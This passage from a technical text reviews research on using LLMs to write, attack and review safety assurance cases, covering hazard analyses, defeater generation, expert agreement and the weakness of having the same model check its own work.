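Writing an assurance case is tedious, so researchers have tried using LLMs to do it. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move. They then had GPT-4o write one five times from a short request and five times with extensive help, including a template for the argument, a worked example from another system, and information from their own hazard analysis.

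| Similarity to the hand-written case | With engineering inputs | Short request only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o could evidently organise material that engineers had already produced. The scores do little to show whether the resulting argument is sound, because the hand-written case has weak points. Odu and colleagues had no access to driving data, so they assumed that the system had shown no erroneous behaviour. Baidu's developers have not reviewed the case either. A model that correctly flagged the missing driving data and stopped the argument there would have scored lower.

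In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write 70 assurance cases about the cybersecurity of a wildfire monitoring system, using evidence it found by searching a company's documents. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) came with a reference to a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The 49 pieces without a reference may be the most useful output, because they could point to documents that the company still has to write.

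They also trained a small language model to judge whether one statement supports another, and tested it on an independent auditor's records for the same product. Its best accuracy was 88%, or about 21 of the 24 pairs of statements in that test. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%.

Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 earlier works on LLMs and assurance arguments, eight of which included an evaluation of the approach. They concluded that none had shown the approach to be effective. Several studies tested whether a model could reproduce an argument written by people, but the examples were small and the model might have seen them in training.

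### LLMs that attack the argument

Finding defeaters looks like a better job for an LLM, since an engineer can check each suggestion and discard the bad ones. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two cases, one about the drone's battery and one about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beams. The model received one claim at a time and no description of either system. It fully matched more than half of the experts' 123 defeaters, partly matched over a third and missed 17. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including birds that attack it in flight.

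GPT-3.5 did worst on defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The experts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5's answers assumed it was. Much stronger models exist now and may do better. The weakness still matters for hazard analysis because an assessor needs someone to question assumptions such as "nobody enters at night".

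Experts can also find it hard to agree on what makes a defeater good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed two experts' ratings of 172 defeaters written by GPT-4. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, depending on the case and the part of the defeater. On the reasons given for the defeaters of a car's cruise control, they agreed 42 times out of 75, about as often as expected by chance.

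Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters that the experts agreed about, and reported an average F1 of 0.84. But on the disputed defeaters, its agreement with either expert (measured by kappa) never exceeded 0.34 for the flaw or the reason. Of its 184 ratings of those defeaters, 169 were the top mark. Such ratings are more uniform, but they would hardly help an engineer separate good defeaters from bad ones.

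Reviewing a finished case combines several of these tasks. Yu and colleagues tested four LLMs as reviewers and found that DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. The models gave some useful comments, but they also invented problems and made remarks too general to act on, so Yu and colleagues still want people to refine the reviews.

### When the AI argues for its own analysis

The robot cell's company could use one LLM to write the hazard analysis, write the assurance case and search the case for defeaters. If the LLM misses the cleaner in all three tasks, the hazard list omits her, the assurance case uses the list as evidence that everyone exposed is covered, and the search for defeaters finds nothing wrong. The assessor then receives three documents that are consistent with each other but share the same omission.

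A short calculation shows how little the third document adds. Before the search, the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the analysis lacks a serious hazard. An independent reviewer would notice such a gap 70% of the time, while the model that made the omission would notice it 10% of the time. Neither reports a gap when there is none. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of a gap is:

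- Independent reviewer: 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%
- Same model: 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 18%

A second model may miss some of the same problems as the first. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters of the claims in a project report. From the overlap between their lists, he estimated that there were about 70 defeaters, of which the models had found about 40. He calls the estimate speculative, partly because shared training data makes the models less independent. Neither list included the defeater he considered most important, although its general category did appear.

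Circular checks can enter a study unnoticed. Ikhwantri and colleagues had an expert co-author rate their small model's explanations, so they cross-checked the ratings with an LLM judge that had not helped generate the cases. But the judge came from the same model family, Qwen, as the model that wrote the cases. The judge also differed sharply from the expert. For one version of the small model, the expert accepted 50% of its decisions and the judge only 11%, so the cross-check did little to confirm the ratings.

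Translation has the same problem. Bloomfield had Gemini translate 285 safety claims into simple logical statements and then back into English. The meaning changed in 36 of them (13%), and comparing the two English versions was a good way to find large changes. But he warns that translating back can hide an error made in the first translation. If Gemini turns a note about a threat assessment into "the assessment is adequate" when the author meant only that somebody performed it, the translation back into English will also read "adequate".

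Bloomfield also raises a deeper objection. In UK nuclear regulation, a company writes a safety case partly to show that it understands its own hazards, and its engineers gain some of that understanding by struggling to write it. If an LLM writes the case, the document may look the same, but the engineers may lack that understanding. An assessor can test for this by asking them to explain an argument without the document, or to say which change to the cell would make the argument fail.

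The AI is therefore more useful for finding defeaters than for showing that there are none. Any defeater it finds deserves an answer, because the engineers can check it against the cell. A search that finds none should count only as much as the tool's record of finding gaps justifies. The company can measure that record by taking old, unpublished analyses, deleting hazards that an LLM actually overlooked, and counting how many of these gaps the tool reports.
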